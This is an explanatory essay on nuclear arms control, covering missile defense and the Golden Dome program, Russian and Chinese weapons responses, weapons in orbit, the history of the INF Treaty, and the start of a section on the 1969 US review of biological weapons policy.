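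The treaty did restrict where the United States could put defenses and what kind it could build. It would not have allowed the Alaskan site, which defends the whole country. It would also have prohibited a November 2020 test in which a Navy ship's interceptor, designed to stop shorter-range missiles, destroyed a target that simulated a long-range one. The Navy can buy many more of these interceptors and move them, so Russian and Chinese planners have to account for more than the 44 interceptors based on land.

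The ground-based interceptors have hit their targets in slightly more than half of about 20 planned tests since 1999. The first test against a target with the range of an intercontinental missile was in 2017. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, the physicists Lamb and Grego (2026) estimate that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defense over about seven decades. They write that no American system has shown that it can stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack.

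Even if it worked reliably, a system of this size would affect Russia and China very differently. Suppose the United States fires four interceptors at each incoming warhead, and each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of hitting it, independently of the others. The 44 interceptors can then engage 11 warheads and stop 96 percent of them on average, or between 10 and 11. Suppose also that a first strike has destroyed nine-tenths of the other side's force and the surviving warheads carry no decoys.

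| Warheads before the first strike | Warheads that survive it | Warheads that reach the United States |
|---|---|---|
| **20 (roughly China's long-range force in 2001)** | 2 | almost none |
| **400** | 40 | about 29 |
| **1,500 (roughly Russia's deployed force)** | 150 | about 139 |

Under these assumptions, the system could have stopped all of China's retaliation in 2001 but would have barely reduced Russia's. Because only a tenth of its warheads would survive a first strike, either country would need about 105 more before the strike to land as many as it could without the American defense. Decoys would lower that number, and additional American interceptors would raise it.

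### Russia's answers

On March 1, 2018, seventeen days before Russia's presidential election, Putin presented a set of new weapons in a televised speech. He described them as a direct response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty (Lamb and Grego, 2026, *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*). Progress on the weapons has been uneven since then.

| Weapon | How it works | Status at the end of 2025 |
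|---|---|---|
| **Avangard** | A glider that rides up on a missile, then maneuvers toward its target at very high speed | In service since 2019, on about a dozen old missiles |
| **Sarmat** | A heavy missile that can carry many warheads and fly over the South Pole | Not in service. One successful flight in 2022, then an explosion that wrecked a test silo in 2024 |
| **Burevestnik** | A nuclear-powered cruise missile with almost unlimited range | In testing. Russia reported a 14,000-kilometer flight in October 2025 |
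| **Poseidon** | A nuclear-powered torpedo for attacking coasts | In testing. Russia reported a run on nuclear power in October 2025 |
| **Kinzhal** | A ballistic missile that an aircraft launches | In use against Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine has shot some down with American Patriot interceptors |
| **Peresvet** | A ground-based laser, apparently for blinding satellites | In service |

Missile defense clearly influenced Avangard, a glider that can maneuver around interceptors and flies most of its course too low for those that work in space. But Soviet engineers began work on such gliders in the 1980s, in response to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, while the treaty was still in force. Russia would have needed a missile like Sarmat in any case, because its heaviest missiles were built in Soviet times at a factory in what is now independent Ukraine. Kinzhal is a weapon for regional wars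 and has little bearing on defenses in Alaska.

Russia's ordinary missiles can already destroy the United States, so Burevestnik and Poseidon are harder to explain without missile defense. They make some sense as insurance against a far better American defense in the future. Russia may also have developed them to show that it was still a great power, and weapons designers like ambitious projects. Sakharov recalled that in the early 1960s, when the United States had no defense against Soviet missiles, he proposed a giant nuclear torpedo for attacking ports.

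Russian officials have also worried about accurate American conventional weapons. They feared that the United States might destroy many Russian silos with cruise missiles, without using nuclear weapons, and then use interceptors to stop whatever Russia launched in return. If that was their fear, missile defense and precision weapons were compatible explanations for Russian concern, because each made the other more dangerous to Russia.

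Russia's new weapons left the United States in about as much danger as before, since it could not stop Russia's older missiles. But the new weapons used up Russian money and skilled labor, and any future treaty will have to deal with weapons that New START mostly did not cover.

### China's larger arsenal

China had better reason than Russia to fear a small defense, but it added warheads slowly for more than 15 years after the American withdrawal. Around 2020 it began a faster buildup, which doubled its arsenal to about 600 warheads. In 2021, researchers using satellite images found three new fields with about 300 missile silos in all. The Pentagon's December 2025 report to Congress estimated that China would have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

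The timing and size of China's buildup suggest that the end of the treaty was not its main cause. If existing American interceptors gave China a reason to add about 105 warheads, as in the example above, those warheads would account for about a third of the increase so far and a smaller share of the increase the Pentagon expects. Chinese planners may, however, have been preparing for better American defenses than exist now.

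The types of weapons China has built are better evidence of its motives. In 2021 it tested a system that put a glider into a partial orbit before sending it down. Such a weapon could approach the United States from the south, away from the interceptors in Alaska and most of the warning radars, so China most likely developed it to evade missile defense. New silos and early warning satellites protect China's missiles against nuclear or conventional attack. Medium-range missiles that can reach American bases in the western Pacific are more relevant to a war over Taiwan. A larger arsenal might also make Washington hesitate to intervene in such a war. President Xi Jinping has said that he wants a world-class military, and a bigger nuclear force may simply be part of that ambition.

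Missile defense probably influenced how China planned to deliver its warheads more than how many it built. Lamb and Grego say that American defenses gave Russia and China an incentive to speed up work on weapons that evade them. That claim is better supported than the broader claim that those defenses caused the whole buildup.

### What Golden Dome would do

For years American policy was to use missile defense against countries such as North Korea and to rely on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China. President Donald Trump changed this on January 27, 2025, with an executive order that called for defending the whole country against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The project, now called Golden Dome, would combine interceptors on land, at sea and in space. The order also called for ways to destroy missiles before launch.

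General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, who runs the program, described more modest first steps in September 2026. He said the priority was defense against a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Decapitation means a surprise attack on a country's leaders. The Pentagon would link existing defenses for this purpose by 2028 and add newer technology, such as directed-energy weapons, by 2035.

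The most disputed part of the plan is a layer of interceptors in orbit. They would hit a missile in its boost phase, the three to five minutes when its engines are burning, before it could release its warheads and decoys. Twelve companies are competing in a prize contest to build the interceptors, and all have passed the first ground tests. Flight tests will begin in 2027.

Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of a constellation of interceptors is always too far from a given missile to reach it in time. CBO estimated in May 2026 that the United States would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to engage ten missiles launched at nearly the same time. If it fired twice at each missile, only about 20 interceptors, or one in 390, would have to be close enough. Air drag would bring each satellite down after about five years, so maintaining the constellation for 20 years would take some 30,000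 satellites, according to TWZ's article on the study, *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*.

CBO priced this layer at $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each of the ten missiles. The Air Force's new Sentinel missile costs roughly $160 million. If the layer's cost rose in proportion to the number of missiles it had to stop, the defender would pay more than 400 times as much as the attacker for each additional missile. In 1985, Paul Nitze had required that the defender pay less than the attacker. Cheaper rockets would do little to change the ratio, because CBO already assumed very low launch prices and found that launches made up less than 5 percent of the layer's cost.

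### Two very different price tags

| Source and date | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **Trump, May 2025** | $175 billion | The whole system, in about three years |
| **CBO, May 2025** | up to $542 billion | Space-based interceptors alone, over 20 years |
| **Guetlein, March 2026** | $185 billion | The Pentagon's program, over ten years |
| **CBO, May 2026** | $1.2 trillion | A system that fits the executive order, over 20 years |

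Guetlein says outside groups estimate the cost by multiplying that of old systems, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). CBO had to invent a design because the Pentagon would not share its own. CBO's design has three ground sites with 60 interceptors each, in addition to the satellites, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. CBO suggested that the Pentagon might be planning a smaller system, or might expect other parts of the defense budget to cover some of the cost. Both are plausible, but a much smaller system would not do what the executive order calls for.

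Congress has provided less money than the administration hoped. In July 2025 it approved $24 billion for missile defense, including $5.6 billion for interceptors in space. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), the administration requested about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome for fiscal 2027, but put all except $400 million of that in a separate reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In September Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated that Congress was unlikely to provide the money in that bill.

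On July 22 the House passed its annual defense authorization bill 216 to 212, after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Both disputes were mostly about the war with Iran. The House bill included less than $400 million for Golden Dome when it left committee. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, which makes a reconciliation bill for the program less likely after January.

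The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of a bill that the committee's Republican majority released on November 16, proposes $9.4 billion through the regular budget. The committee has not set a date to debate the bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Temporary government funding runs out on December 11, and the White House wants an exemption for Golden Dome in the next stopgap bill, according to Breaking Defense, as cited in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The program's deputy director says work is continuing with money from 2026 (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

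### The case for a limited defense

Few informed supporters claim that Golden Dome could stop an all-out Russian attack, and their best argument concerns smaller attacks. Lamb and Grego describe several from an Atlantic Council report that favors homeland defense. North Korea may soon be able to launch 20 missiles with several warheads each. A Russian submarine crew acting without orders could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. Russia or China might fire a dozen missiles with 60 warheads to force the United States to back down in a crisis. An accidental launch of one missile could send five to ten warheads. Deterrence cannot prevent an accident or a launch by a rogue crew, and it may fail against a dictator who thinks he is about to lose power anyway.

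A defense against decapitation could make both sides safer. If a few missiles could kill the president and cut off the military's communications, the United States would have reason to respond very quickly to any warning, including a false one. Interceptors around Washington would give leaders more time, as American officials argued in 1972. Like interceptors around missile silos, they would also protect the ability to retaliate without protecting most cities.

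Supporters also value even an imperfect shield because it makes a small coercive strike less attractive. An attacker who fires five warheads at five targets cannot know which ones will get through. To be confident of success, the attacker must fire many more, and a bigger attack is more likely to bring full retaliation. Supporters also find some support in the record since 2002, as Russia cut its deployed warheads for years while the United States was putting interceptors into silos.

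In 2025 an interviewer asked General Chance Saltzman, the Space Force's chief, whether Golden Dome might be destabilizing. Saltzman answered that a government has a responsibility to protect its citizens from emerging threats, and pointed to China's investment in hypersonic and space weapons.

### How a defense that does not work can provoke

Lamb and Grego argue that a missile shield could leave the United States facing a larger and more varied threat, with no better protection if the shield fails. Russia and China have to plan for what American defenses might do in 10 or 20 years, and a program with a budget in the hundreds of billions of dollars and the aim of stopping any attack gives them reason to prepare for the worst. They could respond with more warheads, gliders, weapons in partial orbit, decoys, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons.

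CBO is more cautious. It concluded that Russia and China could overwhelm its notional system with the forces they already have, but that they might still enlarge those forces to make sure they keep that ability. It called the strategic consequences unclear because they depend on how adversaries perceive the defense. The record since 2002 suggests a weaker claim than Lamb and Grego's prediction that the project will "almost certainly" increase the nuclear threat, since Russia did not enlarge its deployed force in response to the 44 interceptors. But Golden Dome is much more ambitious, and New START no longer limits how many warheads Russia can load onto its missiles.

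The limited version of the project could also make a rival less confident that it can retaliate, a problem its supporters have not solved. It deters a small first strike by making the attacker unsure whether its warheads will get through, but a country planning to retaliate with a few surviving warheads would be just as unsure. Lamb and Grego list "a ragged retaliation", meaning what would be left after an American first strike, among the smaller attacks that a limited system might have to stop. Soviet negotiators suspected in 1969 that American missile defense had this purpose. American officials can say they have no such plan, but they cannot easily build interceptors that work against a small North Korean attack and not against a small Chinese retaliation.

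Interceptors in orbit would have to hit a missile within three to five minutes of launch, leaving a commander almost no time to check whether the alarm was real. Lamb and Grego expect such interceptors to make crises faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. A computer that mistook a large satellite launch for an attack could fire the first shots in space before any leader knew about it.

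A modest defense reassures rivals only if they believe it will stay modest. The ABM Treaty's limits on radars and its ban on space-based systems once helped provide that assurance. If the Pentagon built only a defense of the capital and a limited defense against North Korea, Russia at least could probably accept it. But the executive order calls for far more, and the contest to build interceptors in orbit gives both rivals reason to take that plan seriously.

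In a joint statement on May 20, 2026, after a summit in Beijing, Putin and Xi said that Golden Dome threatened global strategic stability, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Today. They also criticized Washington for letting New START expire. Both governments would have reason to object even to a harmless defense, since they lose leverage over the United States if Americans feel safer. The statement shows that they oppose Golden Dome, but their spending over the next decade will be better evidence of whether they fear it.

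### Weapons in orbit

Missile defense and anti-satellite weapons overlap, because an interceptor that can hit a warhead in space can often hit a satellite too. The United States demonstrated this in 2008 by destroying one of its own failing satellites with a modified ship-based interceptor. China had destroyed an old weather satellite with a missile in 2007, and Russia destroyed a defunct satellite the same way in 2021. In 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which leave clouds of debris. Russia and China did not make the same promise.

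On September 14, 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States had "on-orbit space control weapons" that could defend its forces. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*, reports that Meink would not say what they were, how many there were or whether anyone had tested them. The Space Force told ABC News that commanders could use them for "offensive and defensive purposes", according to The Western Journal's *Air Force Secretary Confirms U.S. Now Has Weapons Deployed in Space*. Meink argued that announcing the weapons would help deterrence but giving details would undermine it. But a rival that knows only that the weapons exist has to guess which of its satellites are in danger.

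American officials present these weapons as a response to adversaries. In February Saltzman said that adversaries had already put interceptors in space. A spokesperson later told TWZ that he meant missiles launched from the ground or from aircraft, and satellites such as China's SJ-21, which has a grappling arm. These were a real threat to American satellites, but they were not quite the interceptors in space that he had described.

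In late October China tested a weapon in orbit that can strike a satellite with a physical projectile. A Pentagon official confirmed the test after Reuters reported it, according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*. The test reportedly left no debris. China's foreign ministry declined to discuss it and said China opposed an arms race in space. Trump replied that the United States was also testing "a lot of things in space". German media have reported that Russia plans to launch a satellite with a nuclear weapon on board, but NATO has not confirmed this, and in 2024 Russia denied developing such a weapon.

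The Chinese test took place about 320 kilometers up, within the band where CBO expects Golden Dome's interceptors to orbit. By destroying only the 20 or so of the 7,800 interceptors that were above its missile fields, an attacker could open a gap for several minutes, long enough to launch. Each side would therefore have a reason to attack first in space during a crisis, just as it does when missiles on the ground are vulnerable.

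International law leaves much of this competition unrestricted. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit but not conventional ones. Russia and China have long promoted a treaty against placing any weapons in space. Common Dreams reports that the United States rejects it because it says the treaty could not be verified and would not adequately cover ground-based anti-satellite missiles. Both objections have merit, though they also suit a country that wants to keep the option of placing weapons in space. The ABM Treaty and New START each prohibited interference with the satellites the two sides used for verification, but both treaties are no longer in force.

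### The Shenzhen declaration

Six months after condemning Golden Dome, Putin and Xi joined Trump in the Shenzhen declaration of November 19, 2026. The full text, published by Global Times as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration also promises a dialogue that will include preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but it sets no limits on warheads, missile defenses or weapons in space.

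The declaration could still lead to talks that include missile defense. China has refused three-way talks on reducing arsenals, so even a promise to discuss nuclear risks goes somewhat further than before. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the wording but wanted "action on disarmament diplomacy", according to The Korea Times. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

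## Intermediate-range missiles in Europe

The superpowers had mostly promised not to build missile defenses in the ABM Treaty, but the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required them to destroy missiles they had recently deployed at great expense. It abolished a whole class of land-based missiles. The Soviet Union, which had set off the competition in 1976 by fielding the new SS-20 missile, destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

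### The SS-20

The Soviet Union had aimed missiles at Western Europe since the late 1950s. By the 1970s these missiles, the SS-4 and SS-5, were obsolete. They took hours to fuel, and most stood at fixed sites that NATO could attack. The SS-20 burned solid fuel and traveled on a large truck, so it could leave its base and hide. It could fly about 5,000 kilometers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Euromissile Showdown* (2020). Cant (1998) writes in *The development of the SS-20* that each of its three warheads could land within 400 meters of its target.

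Historians still lack the documents behind the Soviet decision. The National Security Archive's *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* cites later interviews in which Soviet defense officials called the SS-20 a modernization. One of them, a missile tester, saw it as a chance to replace obsolete weapons and get a mobile missile by reusing part of a longer-range one. The Soviets also based some SS-20s in Asia, within range of China.

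The missile could be hidden, which made it less vulnerable and should have made the Soviets less anxious to fire early. But NATO governments focused on its ability to destroy their airfields, ports and nuclear depots. In 1977 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned that the superpowers' equality in long-range weapons made the imbalance in Europe more dangerous. If the Soviets threatened only Western Europe, an American president might not risk American cities to defend it.

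### NATO's answer

In December 1979 NATO decided to put 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany and 464 cruise missiles in five countries, starting in late 1983. At the same time it offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons, and said it might need fewer missiles if the talks succeeded. In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the whole deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s, SS-4s and SS-5s. The Soviet Union refused to trade missiles it had for missiles the United States had not yet deployed.

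In July 1982, the American negotiator, Paul Nitze, and his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II. Neither government accepted the compromise.

The Pershing II worried Soviet leaders because it was fast and accurate. If one ignores the curvature of the Earth, a ballistic missile on its most efficient path takes about

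√(2*R*/*g*)

seconds to cover a distance *R*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For the Pershing II's official range of 1,800 kilometers this comes to about ten minutes, compared with about 30 for a missile fired from the United States. Soviet officials often spoke of six to eight. In that time they would have had to detect the attack, decide that it was real, reach the leader and send out an order. Their warning satellites watched missile fields in the United States, not West Germany, so the first sign would have come from radar, with even less time left.

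The Pershing II could land within about 30 meters of its target. By the measure used earlier for silos, its warhead of up to 80 kilotons was more than 100 times as dangerous to a hardened target as one of the SS-20's 150-kiloton warheads. A force of 108 missiles was too small to destroy the Soviet Union's roughly 1,400 silos, but it might kill the leaders and cut their communications, leaving the surviving missiles without an order to fire. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) quotes the commander of the Soviet missile defense forces, who called the new American weapons a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple".

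American officials replied that the Pershing II could not reach Moscow, which was about 2,000 kilometers from its bases. Soviet planners thought its true range was longer, and even a shortfall of 200 kilometers would not have reassured a cautious planner. The Soviets also built Perimeter, a partly automated system that entered service in 1985 and could pass on launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership. It reduced the pressure to decide within minutes but added the risk that the system itself would fail.

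The SS-20 left the Soviet Union worse off once NATO responded. In the mid-1970s, no land-based American missile in Europe could come close to reaching Moscow. By the mid-1980s, the United States had missiles there that could strike deep into Soviet territory, while the SS-20 could not reach the American mainland. NATO might have modernized its missiles anyway. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* notes that Western governments were already discussing modernization at length when the Soviets decided to deploy the SS-20. But it is hard to imagine five European governments accepting hundreds of new missiles, despite enormous public protests, without the SS-20 to justify them.

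Western Europe did not become safer either, at least at first. When the first Pershing IIs arrived in November 1983, the Soviets walked out of the talks and moved additional shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

### The war scare of 1983

Earlier that month NATO had held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Historians agree that tensions were already high. On September 1 a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. On September 26 a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed it as a false alarm. Soviet intelligence was also running Project RYaN to detect preparations for a surprise attack. During the exercise some Soviet air and missile units raised their readiness.

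Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought the 1983 Able Archer exercise might be cover for a real attack. Much of the evidence that they did comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, but in 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive's *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983* (2015) presents the board's finding as proof that the scare was real. The Archive has also identified at least four non-routine features of the exercise, including an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers in radio silence.

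Miles found no sign in East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records that leaders feared an attack or considered striking first. RYaN was still a research project, and its designers did not settle its list of 292 indicators until 1986. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mostly with domestic matters. The Soviet alert ended on November 9, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, when leaders who expected a real attack would probably have kept it in place. Miles also points out that the airlift belonged to an earlier exercise in the same autumn series.

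Miles has the better case. The advisory board had little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders thought, while Miles has at least some files from their allies. But many Russian archives remain closed, and he depends partly on what former officials said years later, when they had reason to play down any panic.

Both sides of this dispute can agree that Soviet leaders feared what the United States might soon be able to do. Miles quotes Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, as saying in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. The exercise took place before the Pershing IIs arrived, so it cannot show how the Soviets would have behaved in a crisis with those missiles in place. Petrov's false alarm is more helpful, because his satellites gave at most 25 minutes' warning of an attack from the United States, and a false alarm about Pershing IIs would have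 left less than half that time to work out the mistake.

### What the treaty abolished

Talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. At Reykjavik in October 1986 the two sides moved toward a ceiling of 100 warheads each, none of them in Europe, but Gorbachev tied any agreement to limits on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. On February 28, 1987, he dropped that condition, and by July his government had accepted inspections in principle, according to the US Department of Defense. That month he also gave up the 100 warheads he would have kept in Asia.

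Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on December 8, 1987. It required both countries to destroy all their land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and their launchers, within three years of the treaty taking effect (US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*). Missiles on ships and aircraft were exempt. The treaty covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, since an observer can't easily tell them apart.

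| Missiles destroyed by 1991 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Range of 1,000 to 5,500 km** | 677, including 234 Pershing IIs | 889, including 654 SS-20s |
| **Range of 500 to 1,000 km** | 169 | 957 |
| **Total** | 846 | 1,846 |

The treaty did not require anyone to destroy warheads, and the United States turned some of the Pershing II's into bombs.

Inspectors first checked each side's declared numbers, then watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. Each country could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first, then 15, then 10. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the missile factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometers east of Moscow, and watched its gates around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah, where a company had made Pershing II rocket motors. The Soviet Defense Ministry hired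 young women with language degrees to work with the mostly male Americans at Votkinsk, and some marriages followed, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*.

### Why a ban was easier to check than a ceiling

Under the Reykjavik formula, the Soviets could have kept 33 SS-20s in Asia. Suppose they had secretly kept 20 more, and that in any month the United States had a 10 percent chance of spotting each missile. If all SS-20s had been banned, a single sighting would have proved a violation, and the chance of spotting at least one of the 20 in a given month would have been 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88 percent. But with 33 allowed, any missile the Americans saw might have been a permitted one. They would have had to count 34 at once to prove a violation, and on average they would have seen only about five of the 53 each month.

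A ceiling on missile numbers can work better if the permitted missiles must stay at declared bases, because a missile anywhere else is suspicious. But mobile missiles have to leave their bases for training. A ceiling also allows factories, crews and test flights, which a cheater can use to support a hidden force. Under a complete ban, any test flight is a violation, and missiles gradually become less dependable if nobody can test them or train with them.

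Even a ban needs a clear line between the weapons it forbids and those it permits. The Votkinsk factory still made the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile whose first stage resembled that of the SS-20. An SS-20 could have left the factory inside an SS-25's canister, so the Americans insisted on keeping inspectors there. The inspectors measured and X-rayed canisters and could open up to eight a year.

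### Pressure or Gorbachev

Supporters of the 1979 decision say that the Soviets gave up their missiles only because NATO deployed its own. The Pershing II is the best example of a bargaining chip that worked, unlike MIRVs, which neither government ever traded. NATO had publicly offered to trade it from the start, and the final treaty resembled the offer that the Soviets had rejected in 1981. By then the Soviets had lost hope of stopping the deployment without giving up their own missiles. White House staff had predicted, in a paper held at the Reagan Library, that the Soviets would make serious proposals only as deployment drew near.

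The other explanation credits Gorbachev. When deployment began in November 1983, the Soviet Union responded by walking out of the talks for more than a year and adding missiles of its own. Andropov and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, faced the same Pershing IIs as Gorbachev but did not accept Reagan's terms. Gorbachev had a stagnating economy to repair and thought security had to be mutual. He made concessions that the military balance did not force on him, such as including in the treaty the SS-23, a new missile whose range Soviet officers put at only 400 kilometers.

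Pressure alone cannot explain the delay or the change after 1985. But Gorbachev's new thinking doesn't explain why he would have scrapped 654 SS-20s with nothing in return, and he wanted the Pershing IIs gone badly enough to give up Soviet missiles in exchange. Most likely, NATO's deployment made the trade worth making, and Gorbachev was the first Soviet leader willing to make it. If so, the deployment worked as a bargaining chip, but only after four years of added danger and with a change of Soviet leadership that NATO could not have counted on in 1979.

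A weapon built to be traded away can also become hard to give up. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger criticized the deal in 1987 because they thought Western Europe needed the American missiles whether or not the Soviets had SS-20s, but Reagan went ahead with it.

### How the treaty ended

The inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years, but the ban continued (The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*). In 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. In 2018 American officials said they believed Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometers from such a launcher, then a shorter distance from a mobile one. Together the tests gave Russia a mobile land-based missile of forbidden range.

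Russia said the 9M729 missile could fly only 480 kilometers and displayed a canister and launcher in January 2019, but the display revealed little about the missile's range. NATO governments endorsed the US accusation in December 2018, although the United States did not publish its evidence. More years of inspections might not have settled the dispute, because a different company made the 9M729 and the monitors at Votkinsk would never have seen it.

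Russia made accusations too, the most serious about the American missile defense site in Romania, which used the same kind of launcher that Navy ships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States replied that the land version lacked the equipment to fire Tomahawks. On August 18, 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, it fired one from a launcher of that type on land. The test made the Russian complaint seem more plausible, though it did not prove that the Romanian site could fire Tomahawks.

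China had never joined the treaty. In 2007 Russia and the United States jointly proposed that other countries join, but none did. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would violate the treaty if China were a member. The Trump administration gave six months' notice of withdrawal on February 2, 2019. Russia's violation was the formal reason, but some American officials also wanted to put missiles in Asia, which the treaty would have prevented even if Russia had complied.

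### Deployments since 2019

Russia said it would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. It formally dropped this moratorium in August 2025, partly because of American launchers in Asia, according to The Insider's *Russia demands removal of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026). By then it had fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, estimates that the missile can carry up to six nuclear warheads about 3,500 kilometers. Like the SS-20, the Oreshnik appears to be a longer-range missile with a stage removed.

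Russia has fired the Oreshnik missile at Ukraine three times, without nuclear warheads and causing little damage. In September 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that a Russian brigade equipped with the missile was in Belarus, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus*. The likely base is five kilometers from the Russian border, so the move adds almost nothing to the missile's reach. Centrum.cz's *Zelenskyj varuje* reasonably concludes that the move's purpose is political, and notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how many launchers are there.

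The main new American system is Typhon, a land-based launcher for SM-6 missiles and Tomahawks, which fly about 1,600 kilometers. President Biden agreed in 2024 to send it to Germany temporarily, but the Trump administration effectively shelved the plan in May 2026 (Defense News' *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*). Germany then said it would buy Tomahawks itself. The first delivery is expected in 2031, two years later than planned, according to internal documents described in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026).

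The United States has gone ahead with deployments in Asia. An American general said in October 2026 that the Typhon missile system had been in the Philippines for more than 30 months (Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Typhon Passes Two and a Half Years in Philippine Inventory*). Typhon also arrived in southern Japan in June, and Japanese officials said it would be stored at an American base there after exercises in September. Military Times' *US Army long-range fires make a splash on the frontline with China* (2026) describes the Army's new missiles as largely a response to China's growing arsenal. A commentary in Chinese state media, Global Times' *US Typhon turns Okinawa into missile outpost*, calls the storage plan effectively a permanent deployment and warns of countermeasures.

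A Tomahawk takes nearly two hours to fly 1,600 kilometers, so Typhon does not threaten a rival's leaders as the Pershing II did, although cruise missiles fly low and are hard to detect. The Oreshnik is closer to the Pershing II, since by the same formula it needs only about 14 minutes to reach its full range. A new ban would also have to include China, which has far more land-based missiles of this class than the United States and so would have to destroy many more, as the Soviet Union did.

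## Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return, whereas in the later INF Treaty each superpower gave up missiles because the other did too. On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the country would never use these weapons, which spread disease among people, animals or crops, and that it would get rid of its stocks and limit its research to defense. A treaty followed in 1972, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a huge scale.

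### The review of 1969

The American program dated from the Second World War and was small by 1969, costing about $36 million a year, roughly a fifth of planned spending on chemical warfare. Accidents with chemical weapons and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn criticism of both the chemical and biological programs, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April.

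*US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a report by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, listed arguments for and against keeping a lethal biological arsenal. The arguments for it were that it might help deter others from using such weapons and was a cheap hedge against surprise. The arguments against it were that its effects were hard to confine to a target and that the United States did not seem to need it for deterrence.

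In a summary of the review, the National Security Council staff went further. They thought biological weapons would probably be redundant in a nuclear war. They also thought the weapons would be a poor means of retaliation, because recognizing an attack, responding and infecting the enemy's population would take time. If the attack was secret, the government might never learn who was responsible. The staff set out four possible programs.

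| Program | The staff's judgment | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **All biological weapons** | Unacceptable political costs and highly doubtful military value | Possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| **Only weapons meant to disable people temporarily** | High political costs. Useful mainly for striking first at a poor, unprepared enemy | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
| **Research for offense and defense** | High political costs and doubtful value for offense | Possibly the Joint Chiefs |
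| **Research for defense only** | Enough to meet the threat | Everyone except the Joint Chiefs |

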